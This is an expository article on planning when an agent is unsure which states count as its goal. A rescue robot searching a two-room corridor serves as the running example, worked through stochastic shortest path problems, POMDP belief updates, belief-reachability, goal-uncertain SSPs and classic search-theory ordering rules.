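# Planning toward a goal the agent can only partially recognize

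## Shortest paths, hidden states and beliefs

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means working out how an agent, such as a robot, a computer program or a person, should act to bring about some result. Since the 1960s, researchers have had mathematical models of agents whose actions can fail and whose sensors can be wrong. Most of these models assume that the agent can tell when it has reached its goal, as a delivery robot can if it has an address, or a chess program can by checking for checkmate. But many agents must plan before they know which states of the world would satisfy their goal, whether the present state already does, or, in the hardest cases, what the goal is.

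Two older models supply the tools for such cases. In a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), an agent must reach a known goal as efficiently as possible, although its actions have random outcomes. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent cannot see what state it is in and has to infer it.

A robot in a corridor shows how both work. Room A is one step to the robot's left and room B is two steps to its right. Each step uses one unit of time or battery and always succeeds. Exactly one room holds a victim, an injured person who cannot move. This simplifies the task that motivates *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (2018), by Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues. In that task, a rescue robot may have the map of a building and the number of victims, but only a list of their possible locations.

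### When the robot knows where to go

Suppose first that somebody has told the robot that the victim is in room B.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) defines a state as a description of the system at one moment. Modellers usually want the description to be full enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next, which is the Markov assumption. With the victim in B, the robot's position is enough, so there are four states: room A, the start, the middle cell between the start and B, and room B.

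The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. In the corridor every such probability is 0 or 1, but Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that might reach the next location 90% of the time and otherwise stay where it is. Each action also has a cost, C(s, a). The goal set is the set of states that count as success, here room B alone. Modellers make goal states absorbing and free of cost, so the process never leaves them and adds no further cost after arrival. They can also merge several goal states into one, as Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) note in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem*, so many papers refer to "the" goal state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

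To solve an SSP is to find the policy that reaches the goal set at the lowest expected total cost. Write V\*(s) for that lowest cost when the agent starts from s. It is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \,\Big]$$

In words, the agent should pick the action that minimizes the sum of the action's cost and the value of wherever it leads, and that minimum is the value of the current state. In the corridor the values are 0 in room B, 1 in the middle cell, 2 at the start and 3 in room A. If steps succeeded only 90% of the time, each would take 1/0.9 tries on average, and the value at the start would rise from 2 to about 2.22.

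The Bellman equation is useful only if it has a single solution and that solution is the lowest expected cost. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) gave the conditions that most later work has adopted. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. The paper assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state. It proves that, under these assumptions and with finitely many states and actions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution and some proper policy is optimal.

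The need for a proper policy is obvious. Two toy problems from the same paper show why it also matters that improper policies have infinite cost. In the first, there is a single state outside the goal, where the agent can leave for the goal at a cost of 2 or wait at a cost of 1. The Bellman equation is V = min{1 + V, 2}, and its only solution is V = 2. Value iteration finds this solution by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side: from 0 it gives 1, then 2, and then stays at 2. Under the two assumptions, it converges from any initial guess. In the second problem, waiting means going round a loop at no cost, while leaving has a cost of −1, which is a gain. The equation becomes V = min{−1, V}. The optimal cost is −1, but every lower number also solves the equation. An agent that circles forever now incurs no cost, and the equation no longer determines the answer. Bertsekas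 and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, warn that when there are cycles of zero or negative cost, value iteration may miss the optimal costs and an improper policy may even be optimal.

This problem does not arise in the corridor, because every step has a positive cost and wandering forever therefore has infinite total cost. It arises when the agent incurs a cost only on deciding to stop, a class of problems that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis explicitly exclude from their theorem.

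Discounting is a popular way to keep costs finite without any of this. It multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. This can go badly wrong when the agent has a goal to reach. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, points out that a policy that circles forever has a finite discounted cost, which can be lower than that of any policy sure to reach the goal. For example, if γ = 0.95, waiting forever at one unit a step costs 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units. If reaching the goal costs 25, the lowest-cost policy is to wait forever. The SSP rules this out. It is also the more general model, because one can rewrite a discounted problem as an SSP in which the task ends with probability 1 − γ after each step.

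Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh's 1962 work on pursuing a moving target. Others had since given it two more names, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added a fourth. They also extended earlier work by allowing positive and negative costs in the same problem. Their two assumptions are still the usual ones. *OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2026) adopts them for an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities while acting, and *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (Zhang and Ornik, 2026) adopts them for a robot that loses track of its position in parts of its terrain.

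### When the robot has only a map

Without the tip, the robot still has its map, sees its own position and knows that one of the rooms holds the victim. It doesn't know which one, only that the victim is in room A with probability p.

The positions, moves and step costs of the SSP are unchanged, and wandering forever still has infinite cost. But the planner can no longer write down the goal set, which is a more basic requirement than either assumption about policies. The goal set is either {A} or {B}, and until the planner knows which, there is no state at which to set V\* to zero, so it has no starting value from which to work back with the Bellman equation. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the same reason for saying that their rescue problem is not a standard SSP.

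Each goal set, taken alone, gives an SSP with a proper policy, but no policy that assigns one action to each position is proper for both. If the rule at the start is "go left", the robot enters room A, finds nobody, returns to the start, and is sent left again. If the rule at the start is "go right", the rule in the middle cell must also be "go right", or the robot would never reach room B. But then a robot that finds B empty and steps back into the middle cell is sent into B again, and it never reaches A. Choosing the direction by coin toss at every visit to the start or the middle cell would eventually get the robot to the victim, but it might repeatedly visit a room it had already searched. To avoid these repeat visits, the robot needs to remember where it has been.

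We can try to repair the model with an idea from Eaton and Zadeh's treatment of pursuit. Their target moved at random, so no fixed place could serve as the destination. They defined the state as the pair of positions, pursuer's and target's, which gave the problem a fixed goal. Here, a state can likewise consist of the robot's position and the victim's room. This gives eight states instead of four, and the goal set is known exactly. It contains the pairs "robot in A, victim in A" and "robot in B, victim in B". The problem defined on these pairs is an ordinary SSP, with a Bellman equation and proper policies.

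The robot cannot follow those policies, however, because it sees only one element of the pair. Uncertainty about the goal has become uncertainty about the state, which is useful because there is a well-developed theory of agents that cannot see their state.

### Beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, and costs or rewards. The SSP is the goal-seeking case of this model. In an MDP, the agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows its current state. In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation o instead of the state, and the model includes the probability O(s′, a, o) of that observation when action a has led to state s′.

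Observations can be incomplete or noisy. Boutilier and colleagues' office robot can detect mail only when the robot is in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss it. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes the simplest noisy case, a world with two states and a sensor that is right 80% of the time.

An agent in this position could record everything it has done and observed, but the record would grow without limit. It can instead keep a belief, a probability distribution b over the states. If the agent computes the belief correctly, it can decide as well as it could with the full record, because the belief contains everything in the record that bears on the present state. Spaan credits the idea to Stratonovich, Dynkin and Åström, who published their work between 1960 and 1965. Åström's paper was *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with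 Incomplete State Information I* (1965). The idea reached artificial intelligence much later, chiefly through *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), in which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra presented the results from operations research to AI readers and added an algorithm of their own.

After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

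$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\, \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an example with four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal cell when it is there, but the other three cells look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If the agent runs into a wall at the end of the row, it stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells. It moves east and does not see the goal.

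| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After the move, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The middle row is the prediction. For example, cell 2 gets probability 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300 because the agent may have started in cell 1 and moved as intended. The agent then doesn't see the goal, which rules out cell 3, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.667, gives the last row. The agent therefore learns about its location even when it doesn't see the goal. If it moves east once more and again sees no goal, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736.

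The update is even simpler for the victim in the corridor, who does not move, so the robot has no movement to predict. It multiplies the old probability of each room by the likelihood of the observation if the victim is there, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Case-Guided Sequential Assay Planning in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses the same shortcut to choose a series of laboratory tests when the hidden state stays fixed. If the robot has Spaan's 80% sensor and p starts at 0.5, one reading in favour of room A raises p to 0.8, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A contrary reading would then return p to 0.8. No number of such readings brings p to exactly 1.

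Beliefs also make it possible to plan. The agent does not know its state, but it does know its belief, and so one can treat the belief itself as the state of a new, fully visible process, the belief MDP. An action costs what it would cost on average under the belief, C(b, a) = Σ b(s) C(s, a). Each possible observation then leads to its own updated belief, which we may write b with the subscripts a and o. For a task with undiscounted costs the Bellman equation keeps its shape:

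$$V^*(b) = \min_a \Big[\, C(b,a) + \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b_{a,o}) \,\Big]$$

This formulation has no separate term for curiosity. It compares moving nearer to a room and pausing to use the sensor on the same scale. A single action can also both move the robot and give it information. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. The same minimisation determines which room the corridor robot should try first.

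Kaelbling and colleagues also raise the worry that, under this construction, the agent appears to earn its reward "for merely believing" that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so a state to which it gives probability 0.9 is the true one nine times in ten. This answer is sound, but it depends entirely on the model being correct. If the model is wrong, the policy that looks best under the agent's beliefs may perform poorly.

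The other difficulty is the size of the belief space. Even a world with finitely many states has a continuum of beliefs, and *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) gives this as a reason why practical planners approximate. The beliefs over two hidden possibilities form a line segment, those over three form a triangle, and each further possibility adds a dimension. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) states that solving the general infinite-horizon case exactly is undecidable. The corridor is much easier because its belief MDP needs only the robot's position and the single number p.

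The belief MDP still needs its own goal set, which the original problem does not determine. In an SSP the agent sees its state, so it knows when it has reached the goal. When the state is hidden, the agent can be at the goal without knowing it. Hansen describes how Patek, who extended the SSP to hidden states, ruled this out by assuming that the agent receives a special observation whenever it arrives at the terminal state and at no other time. Zhang and Ornik do something similar for their robot, which crosses regions where it has no measurement of its position. They require the target to lie outside those regions, so that the robot can verify its arrival directly. In the corridor, the matching assumption is that the robot sees the victim as soon as it enters the right room, but even a little smoke would make that assumption false.

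## Reaching a goal and knowing that it has been reached

Smoke in the corridor prevents the robot from seeing that it has reached the victim, but does not move the victim or slow the robot down. Whether it has arrived is one of three things a robot may not know about its goal, and each calls for a different remedy.

The robot may know what counts as success but not where to find it. This is the case in the corridor when the air is clear, because the robot will recognise the right room when it enters.

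The robot may also be unable to tell whether it has reached its goal. Suppose it knows that the victim is in room B but has lost track of its own position in thick smoke. It knows the goal set exactly, but may already be beside the victim without realising it.

Finally, the robot may not know what counts as success. An operator radios "make the victim safe", and the robot cannot tell whether this means giving first aid or carrying the person out. Better sensors would not help, because nothing in the room shows what the operator meant. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) deals with a related case, in which an agent plans without knowing another agent's goal.

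A modeller can represent any of these unknowns as a hidden part of the state, like the victim's room in the corridor. The robot's options for dealing with them depend on when it learns their true values.

| What the robot does not know | It learns on arrival | It learns later | It never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the victim is | It enters the room and sees the victim | It leaves a medical kit in a smoky room, and a crew reports afterwards that the victim was there | It leaves a kit in each room and hears nothing |
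| Whether it is beside the victim now | Impossible | The smoke clears after some minutes | It has to leave on its best estimate |
| What "safe" means | The operator is watching by camera and confirms at once | A review the next day finds that the victim needed carrying out | Nobody comments |

One cell is impossible because a robot that learns the truth on arrival can, by definition, tell whether it has succeeded. Learning the truth later helps the current rescue only if the robot can still act on it. The robot may return to the right room after the crew's report, but the next day's review can only improve the next rescue.

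### Being there and knowing it

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, define two objectives that separate arriving from knowing. Let X be the set of target states, s_t the state at step t, and B_t the agent's belief at that step. Then

$$\text{Reach}(X):\quad s_t \in X \ \text{ for some } t \ge 0$$

$$\text{Belief-Reach}(X):\quad B_t(s) = 1 \ \text{ for some } t \ge 0 \text{ and some } s \in X$$

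Reachability requires the agent to visit a target state at least once. Belief-reachability requires the agent's belief to put all its probability on one target state at some step. The value of an objective is the highest probability of satisfying it that policies can attain or approach. If the model is correct, an agent that assigns probability 1 to a state is in that state, so the value of belief-reachability cannot exceed the value of reachability.

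The value of belief-reachability can be much lower than the value of reachability. Suppose the robot starts in the middle cell, next to room B, and has been told that the victim is in B. The floor is slippery, so each attempt to roll forward succeeds with probability 1/2. The robot cannot sense whether it has moved, and once it is in B, the far wall stops it from going further. After n attempts it is in B with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.875 after three attempts and above 0.999 after ten. If it keeps trying, it reaches B with probability 1, so the value of reachability is 1. But no finite number of attempts raises its belief that it is in B to 1, so the value of belief-reachability is 0.

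Belief-reachability is also stricter than certainty of success. Suppose the robot touches the victim in the smoke but has lost count of its moves, so they may both be in A or both in B. The robot is certain that it has succeeded, but its belief is split between two target states. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) uses a weaker condition, which counts any belief that gives no probability to states outside the goal set as a goal belief. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) likewise requires only that the probabilities of the goal states sum to 1. Merging the target states into one removes the difference. The stricter condition suits the problems that Asadi and colleagues study, where the agent occasionally observes the exact state.

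### Two ways to supply the missing knowledge

Despite this gap, Asadi and colleagues can turn any reachability problem into a belief-reachability problem with the same value. They first make the target a single absorbing state s\*. Then they add a test action and two more absorbing states, ⊤ and ⊥. The test takes the agent to ⊤ if it was in s\* and to ⊥ if it was anywhere else, and the agent learns which of the two it has reached. The new objective is to reach ⊤ and know that it has been reached.

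The new value equals the old one. It cannot be higher, because the only way into ⊤ is through s\*. It is also no lower, because the agent can follow a policy that comes close to the best probability of reaching s\* for long enough and then use the test. An agent that arrived early will still be in s\* when the test comes. On the slippery floor, n attempts followed by the test succeed with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

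The agent can use the test only once. If it could continue after failing the test, the test would amount to a new sensor and could improve the agent's chances wherever a wrong move is irreversible.

The construction preserves the value, but it doesn't guarantee that some policy still attains it. In the original problem, the robot that keeps rolling forward reaches B with probability 1. In the new one, it must eventually stop and take the test, and whenever it does, there is some chance that it is too early. Asadi and colleagues discuss a similar example with two actions, "wait" and "commit", and no observations. Waiting moves the agent from an unready state to a ready one with probability 1/2. Committing succeeds from the ready state and fails permanently from the unready one. The agent has to commit successfully again and again. By waiting longer each time, it can bring the probability of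 never failing as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy makes that probability exactly 1.

Bork and colleagues change the problem so that the agent receives a signal, which it previously lacked, when it reaches a goal. They study the total reward, or cost, that an agent accumulates up to its first visit to a goal state. For each goal state they create a copy with an observation that occurs nowhere else, and they redirect to the copy every transition that led to the original. The reward for the final move stays the same, and the agent must then stay in the copy at no cost. They prove that every policy in the old problem has the same expected total as its counterpart in the new one, and conclude that goal states can be assumed visible without loss of generality.

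This is correct for the problem as posed, because the total stops growing at the first visit to the goal, whether or not the agent notices. An agent that doesn't know whether it has reached the goal can therefore always plan as though it hasn't, since nothing it does after arriving makes any difference.

In the smoky corridor, with each room equally likely, the robot can visit A and then B. If the victim is in A, only one step counts, because this model does not count the three further steps to B. If the victim is in B, all four steps count. The average is 2.5 steps, the same as for a robot in clear air that takes this route and stops on seeing the victim.

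This result also reconciles two definitions in the literature. A Goal-POMDP is a POMDP with positive action costs and no discounting, in which the agent must reach a target at the lowest expected cost. Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee (2018), in *Goal-HSVI*, include a special observation in the definition, so that the agent is "always certain" when it reaches the target. In *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, by Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), the agent must reach an absorbing, cost-free target with probability 1 but need not know that it has done so. By Bork and colleagues' argument, adding this observation does not change the optimal cost. Patek's assumption of a special arrival signal is harmless for the same reason, provided that costs stop at the goal.

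A real robot's battery keeps draining after it has passed the victim, so an arrival signal changes the problem. Suppose that every attempt on the slippery floor uses one unit of charge until the robot itself ends the search. With an arrival signal, it would stop after two attempts on average and always be in the right place. Without one, it has to choose a number of attempts n, use n units of charge, and accept a failure probability of 1/2ⁿ.

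The proof does not apply to an agent that must decide when to end its own task, because Bork and colleagues treat two policies as equivalent if they differ only after the agent has reached a goal state. "Stop" and "keep rolling" can differ in just this way. A modeller can still use the construction by changing the goal state from "is beside the victim" to "has declared the search over while beside the victim". Making the new goal state visible to the robot does no harm, because the robot has already declared the search over when it reaches that state. The state plays the same role as ⊤ in the reduction of Asadi and colleagues.

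### What ends the task

So far the task has ended in one of two ways. The world can end it, as checkmate ends a game of chess, or the agent can end it with a termination action, whether or not it has reached the goal. *Indefinite-Horizon POMDPs with Action-Based Termination* (Hansen, 2007) covers problems of the second kind. Blumenthal and Shani use a third rule, under which the task ends when the agent's belief in success reaches 1. Their optimal policy minimises the expected number of steps until then. The three rules give very different results on the slippery floor.

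| What ends the task | Expected attempts | Probability of being in B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in B | 2 | 1 |
| A belief of 1 that the robot is in B | Infinite | The task never ends |
| A declaration after 5 attempts | 5 | 0.969 |
| A declaration after 10 attempts | 10 | 0.999 |

The number of attempts needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If the target emits its own signal, the first two rules are equivalent, because the signal raises the agent's belief that it has reached the target to 1.

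Blumenthal and Shani's planner searches a tree of simulated futures. At each node, it checks whether every possible starting state that fits the actions and observations so far would now have led to a state in the goal set. If so, the agent can be certain that it has reached the goal. The check depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable they are.

At the edge of the tree, however, the planner estimates how many steps remain by simulating forwards from one possible state, stopping when that state enters the goal set. On the slippery floor, it would estimate about two steps for an agent that will never know it has finished. Blumenthal and Shani recognise that simulations guided by a single state poorly estimate the value of missing information. One of their two heuristics therefore tracks a set of possible states and uses simulated observations to rule some out.

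An agent that passes through its goal without recognizing it succeeds under some rules and fails under others. Suppose the robot enters A in the smoke, misses the victim lying there, and goes on to B. It has satisfied reachability, and its cost stopped accumulating at 1, but it has not satisfied belief-reachability. If it declares success in B, it is wrong. The visit was enough if the robot's job was to drop a medical kit in each room, but not if its job was to stay with the victim. Asadi and colleagues rightly say that making target states absorbing doesn't change the value of reachability, but doing so assumes that a visit is enough.

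Absorbing states can also give the robot information by accident. Suppose the robot can see its position but not the victim, and the model freezes it in A if the victim is there. The robot tries to leave, sees that it has not moved, and infers that it has succeeded. If it moves, the victim must be in B. This modelling convenience has raised the value of belief-reachability from 0 to 1. A safer method is to let the robot move freely and add a hidden yes-or-no variable that records whether it has been in the victim's room.

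The same variable also covers cases where the robot learns that it reached the goal only after leaving it. If the smoke lifts while the robot is in B and the room is empty, the robot can work out that the victim was in A. It now knows that it visited the right room, but it fails the original test of belief-reachability because it is no longer there. It passes if the target is instead the set of all states in which the variable is "yes".

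### Goals about knowledge

Some planners include the required knowledge in the goal. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) does this for a mobile robot that receives instructions in ordinary language. For a statement such as "the drawer is empty", the software stores two yes-or-no facts: whether it is known to be true and whether it is known to be false. If both are "no", the statement's truth is unknown. The goal must be true in the robot's final belief.

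In one task the robot has to clear a closed drawer and put anything it finds into a paper bin. Even if the drawer is already empty, the robot has to look, because it has not met its goal until it knows the drawer is empty. The planner treats looking as two actions, one in which the robot finds the drawer empty and one in which it finds something, and can assume whichever outcome suits its plan. If the robot then opens the drawer and sees a blue block, it updates its belief, makes a new plan and moves the block to the bin.

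The same system shows how an agent can become certain of something false. The robot uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text together, to check whether the drawer is empty. Zhao and colleagues assume for simplicity that perception is perfectly accurate and that a fact stays as observed unless the robot changes it. If the network overlooks a small block, the robot becomes certain that the drawer is empty and stops. Replanning can correct for surprises during the task, but the robot makes no more observations after it stops. This risk is greatest when the task ends as soon as the robot believes it has reached the goal. If the task ends only when the goal has actually been reached, a mistaken belief does not count as success. A designer can penalize false declarations of success, but the penalty will affect the robot's plan only if its planning model allows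 for perception errors.

Three values cannot express a goal such as "be 95% sure". *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) therefore states goals as inequalities on the belief. Its example is a drone looking for a target on a grid. The drone's sensor covers only the cell below and the adjacent cells, and reports either a quadrant or nothing. If the target is in the next cell to the north, the sensor reports north-east or north-west with equal probability. If the target is directly below, all four quadrants are equally likely. The drone succeeds when the probability that the target is in any one cell reaches a threshold c.

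The hidden state, which consists of the drone's position and the target's, does not determine whether the drone has reached its goal of locating the target. The drone may be directly above the target after a lucky first move, or after a long search that has left only one plausible cell. The hidden state is the same in both cases, but the drone has located the target only in the second.

Xuan and Wang combine such inequalities into formulas using operators like "until" and "eventually". For example, a drone might have to keep its probability of hitting an obstacle below 5% until it has located the target. They build a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states, to track how much of the formula the drone has satisfied. This turns the problem back into ordinary reachability, but over pairs of a belief and an automaton state.

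How likely an agent is to reach such a goal can depend on how the goal is worded. Suppose the corridor robot initially considers the two rooms equally likely, and its goal is to become 95% sure that the victim is in A. If its model is correct, the victim will be in A in at least 95% of the cases where it becomes that sure. But the victim is in A only half the time, so the robot can succeed with probability at most 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, however good its sensor is. If the goal is instead to become 95% sure which room the victim is in, a robot whose sensor is right 80% of the time will succeed with probability 1, provided it can keep taking independent readings. It needs three more readings for one room than for the other.

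## Goals that are recognised on arrival

In clear air, the corridor robot always sees its own position, and it sees whether the victim is in a room as soon as it enters. It only has to work out where to look first. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed the goal-uncertain SSP (GUSSP) for this case, in which the agent sees its state but has only a belief about which states are goals. Because the model excludes noisy sensors, its problems reduce to ordinary SSPs.

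### The model

A GUSSP is a tuple ⟨X, S, A, T, C, s₀, S_G, P_G, Ω, O⟩. The states S, actions A, transition probabilities T, costs C and start state s₀ are those of an ordinary SSP. S_G is the fixed set of true goals, which the agent does not know. The agent knows only P_G, a set of potential goals that includes all the true ones. In the corridor, P_G contains room A and room B.

A goal configuration is any non-empty set of potential goals that could be the whole goal set. The corridor has three: {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The last has probability 0 because there is only one victim. With n potential goals, there are 2ⁿ − 1 configurations. A full state in X is a pair ⟨s, g⟩ of a position s and a configuration g, and the agent sees s but not g.

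After every action the agent receives an observation ω from the set Ω, whose members are again the configurations. The observation function O gives the probability of each one, and how much the agent learns depends on where it is:

- At a true goal, it observes the true configuration with probability 1.
- At a landmark, a state that is not itself a potential goal, it learns for certain about some potential goals nearby. If the middle cell had a window into room B, it would be a landmark.
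- At any other state that is not a potential goal, every observation has probability 1/|Ω| whatever the configuration, so the agent learns nothing.

Saisubramanian and colleagues call such an observation function myopic, because it informs the agent only about its immediate surroundings, as a robot's short-range sensors do. The goals do not move, so the belief update needs no prediction step. When the agent arrives at s′ and observes ω, its new belief in configuration g is

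$$b'(g) = \frac{O(a,\langle s',g\rangle,\omega)\, b(g)}{\sum_{h} O(a,\langle s',h\rangle,\omega)\, b(h)}$$

where h runs over all configurations. The task ends when the agent is certain of the full state ⟨s, g⟩ and s belongs to g. The model also keeps the two standard SSP assumptions about proper and improper policies.

The definition does not specify what the agent observes when a potential goal turns out to be false, such as an empty room. Presumably the agent learns that this state is not a goal and rules out every configuration containing it. Suppose one victim is in one of three rooms, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the robot finds the first room empty, the probabilities for the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

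The agent observes the whole configuration on reaching any true goal, which is odd when there may be several goals. A robot that found one victim would learn at once where all the others were, so its observations would not really be myopic. A designer could instead end the task when every configuration that is still possible includes the current state as a goal. Bork and colleagues use this weaker condition, which the agent can meet without knowing about any other room. With a single victim, the two conditions are the same.

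### Why the beliefs are finite in number

Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that a GUSSP with myopic observations has finitely many reachable beliefs. Their proof assumes that each observation either sets the belief in a configuration to 0 or 1, or leaves it unchanged. This assumption holds for two rooms with one victim but not for three rooms with one victim, as the change from 0.3 to 0.6 shows. The conclusion is still correct, but for a slightly different reason.

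Under any given configuration, an informative observation is either certain or impossible. The belief update therefore removes the configurations that the observation contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. So the belief at any time is the initial belief restricted to the remaining configurations. It does not depend on the order of the observations, and revisiting an empty room does not change it. A finite set of configurations has finitely many subsets, so there are finitely many beliefs.

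Pairing these beliefs with the agent's possible positions gives a finite belief MDP. Its goal states are those in which the agent is at a goal and knows it. The remaining assumptions carry over, so the belief MDP is an SSP and any SSP algorithm can solve it. Saisubramanian and colleagues call it the compiled SSP. In the corridor example, the robot's belief that the victim is in room A can only be p, 0 or 1. The robot can reach ten combinations of position and belief, and in two of them it has found the victim.

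This argument holds even when movement is unreliable, because the robot sees where it ends up, but it can fail when observation is unreliable. A sensor that is right 80% of the time never rules out a configuration, and each further reading in favour of room A produces a new belief. In the worst case, every sequence of observations leads to a different belief, so there are on the order of |Ω|^h beliefs after h steps. Because a GUSSP sets no limit on the number of steps, the belief MDP can be infinite, and Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the problem may then be undecidable.

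GUSSPs with myopic observations are therefore a well-behaved subset of Goal-POMDPs, whose observations may be noisy. In *Finding Objects through Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2013), Trevizan and Veloso had already formulated the search for an object in a known environment as an SSP and given it to general-purpose planners.

The number of possible beliefs can be finite but still very large. If the robot is looking for one victim and can visit the rooms in any order, an unsuccessful search of n rooms can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 different beliefs, one for each set of rooms that may still hold the victim. Twenty rooms give more than a million. A straight corridor gives far fewer, because the rooms already searched always form one unbroken stretch around the start. With ten rooms on each side, there are at most 11 × 11 = 121 such stretches.

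### Which room to search first

The compiled SSP for the corridor is small enough to solve by hand. If the robot searches A first, it takes one step, and with probability 1 − p it finds the room empty and needs three more to reach B. If it searches B first, it takes two steps, and with probability p it needs three more to reach A. The expected costs are

$$\text{A first: } 1 + 3(1-p) = 4 - 3p \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } 2 + 3p$$

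Both are 3 at p = 1/3. The robot should begin with A if p is higher and with B if it is lower. Because B is twice as far away, the robot should still begin with A when the victim is only somewhat more likely to be in B.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also offer two shortcuts that avoid building the compiled SSP. In both, the agent picks one potential goal, plans as if it were certainly the true one, and picks another if it turns out to be false. One version picks the most likely goal and the other picks the closest. In the corridor, each leads to a poor choice over a different range of beliefs.

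| Belief in A | Cost of A first | Cost of B first | Best choice | Most likely goal | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | B | B | A (wrong) |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | A | B (wrong) | A |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.7 | A | A | A |

Choosing the most likely goal fails when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the loss approaches one step as p approaches 1/2. Choosing the closest goal fails when p is below 1/3, and the loss approaches two steps as p approaches 0.

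The robot should begin with the room that has the higher probability per unit of distance. If A is at distance a on one side of the start and B is at distance b on the other, the same calculation shows that A should come first when p/a is greater than (1 − p)/b. The right choice therefore depends on the robot's position as well as its belief. From the middle cell, A is two steps away and B is one, so the robot should turn back towards A only if p exceeds 2/3.

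This is a classic result of search theory, a field that grew out of the hunt for submarines. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the field to a US Navy operations research group in the Second World War. In the field's basic problem, as Stone describes it in *Optimal Bayesian Search for Moving Targets*, a searcher divides a limited amount of effort among locations to maximize the chance of finding the target. Stone reports that researchers have solved this problem in great generality for targets that stay still, and that the US Coast Guard uses the theory to find people and boats lost at sea.

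In the simplest version, the target is in one of several boxes, and box i takes time tᵢ to open and holds the target with probability pᵢ. Suppose boxes i and j are opened one after the other. Opening i first delays j by tᵢ, which matters only if the target is in j, so it adds pⱼtᵢ to the expected time. Opening j first adds pᵢtⱼ. Box i should therefore come first if pᵢ/tᵢ is greater than pⱼ/tⱼ, and the best order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) credits this solution to Bellman's 1957 book and notes that it is equivalent to a 1956 rule for scheduling jobs.

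The corridor differs from the boxes only in that the robot has to walk back from an empty room. This doubles the difference in cost between the two orders but does not change which is better. The same is true for any number of rooms, as long as each has its own passage from the start. The robot walks each wrong passage it tries twice and the right one once, so its expected cost is twice that of the matching box search, minus the average distance from the start to the victim. That average is the same for every order.

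A similar rule applies when a search can miss the target: at each step, the searcher should open the box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost, given the current belief. Ross attributes this rule to Blackwell in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*. Lidbetter gives an example with two equally likely boxes, where searching the correct box finds the target with probability 1/2. After one failed search, the probability that the target is in the opened box falls to 1/3, so the searcher switches to the other. If that search also fails, the boxes are equally likely again and the searcher can open either.

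Lidbetter's main subject is the game in which an opponent hides the target. The same reasoning gives the robot in the corridor a way to act when it has no trustworthy belief. The opponent does best by choosing A with probability 1/3, which makes the robot indifferent between searching A first and searching B first. The robot can toss a fair coin to pick its first room. If the victim is in A, the search takes one step or five, and if the victim is in B, it takes four or two. The average is three steps either way, so the robot cannot do worse on average than at the least favourable belief.

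### Searching a larger building

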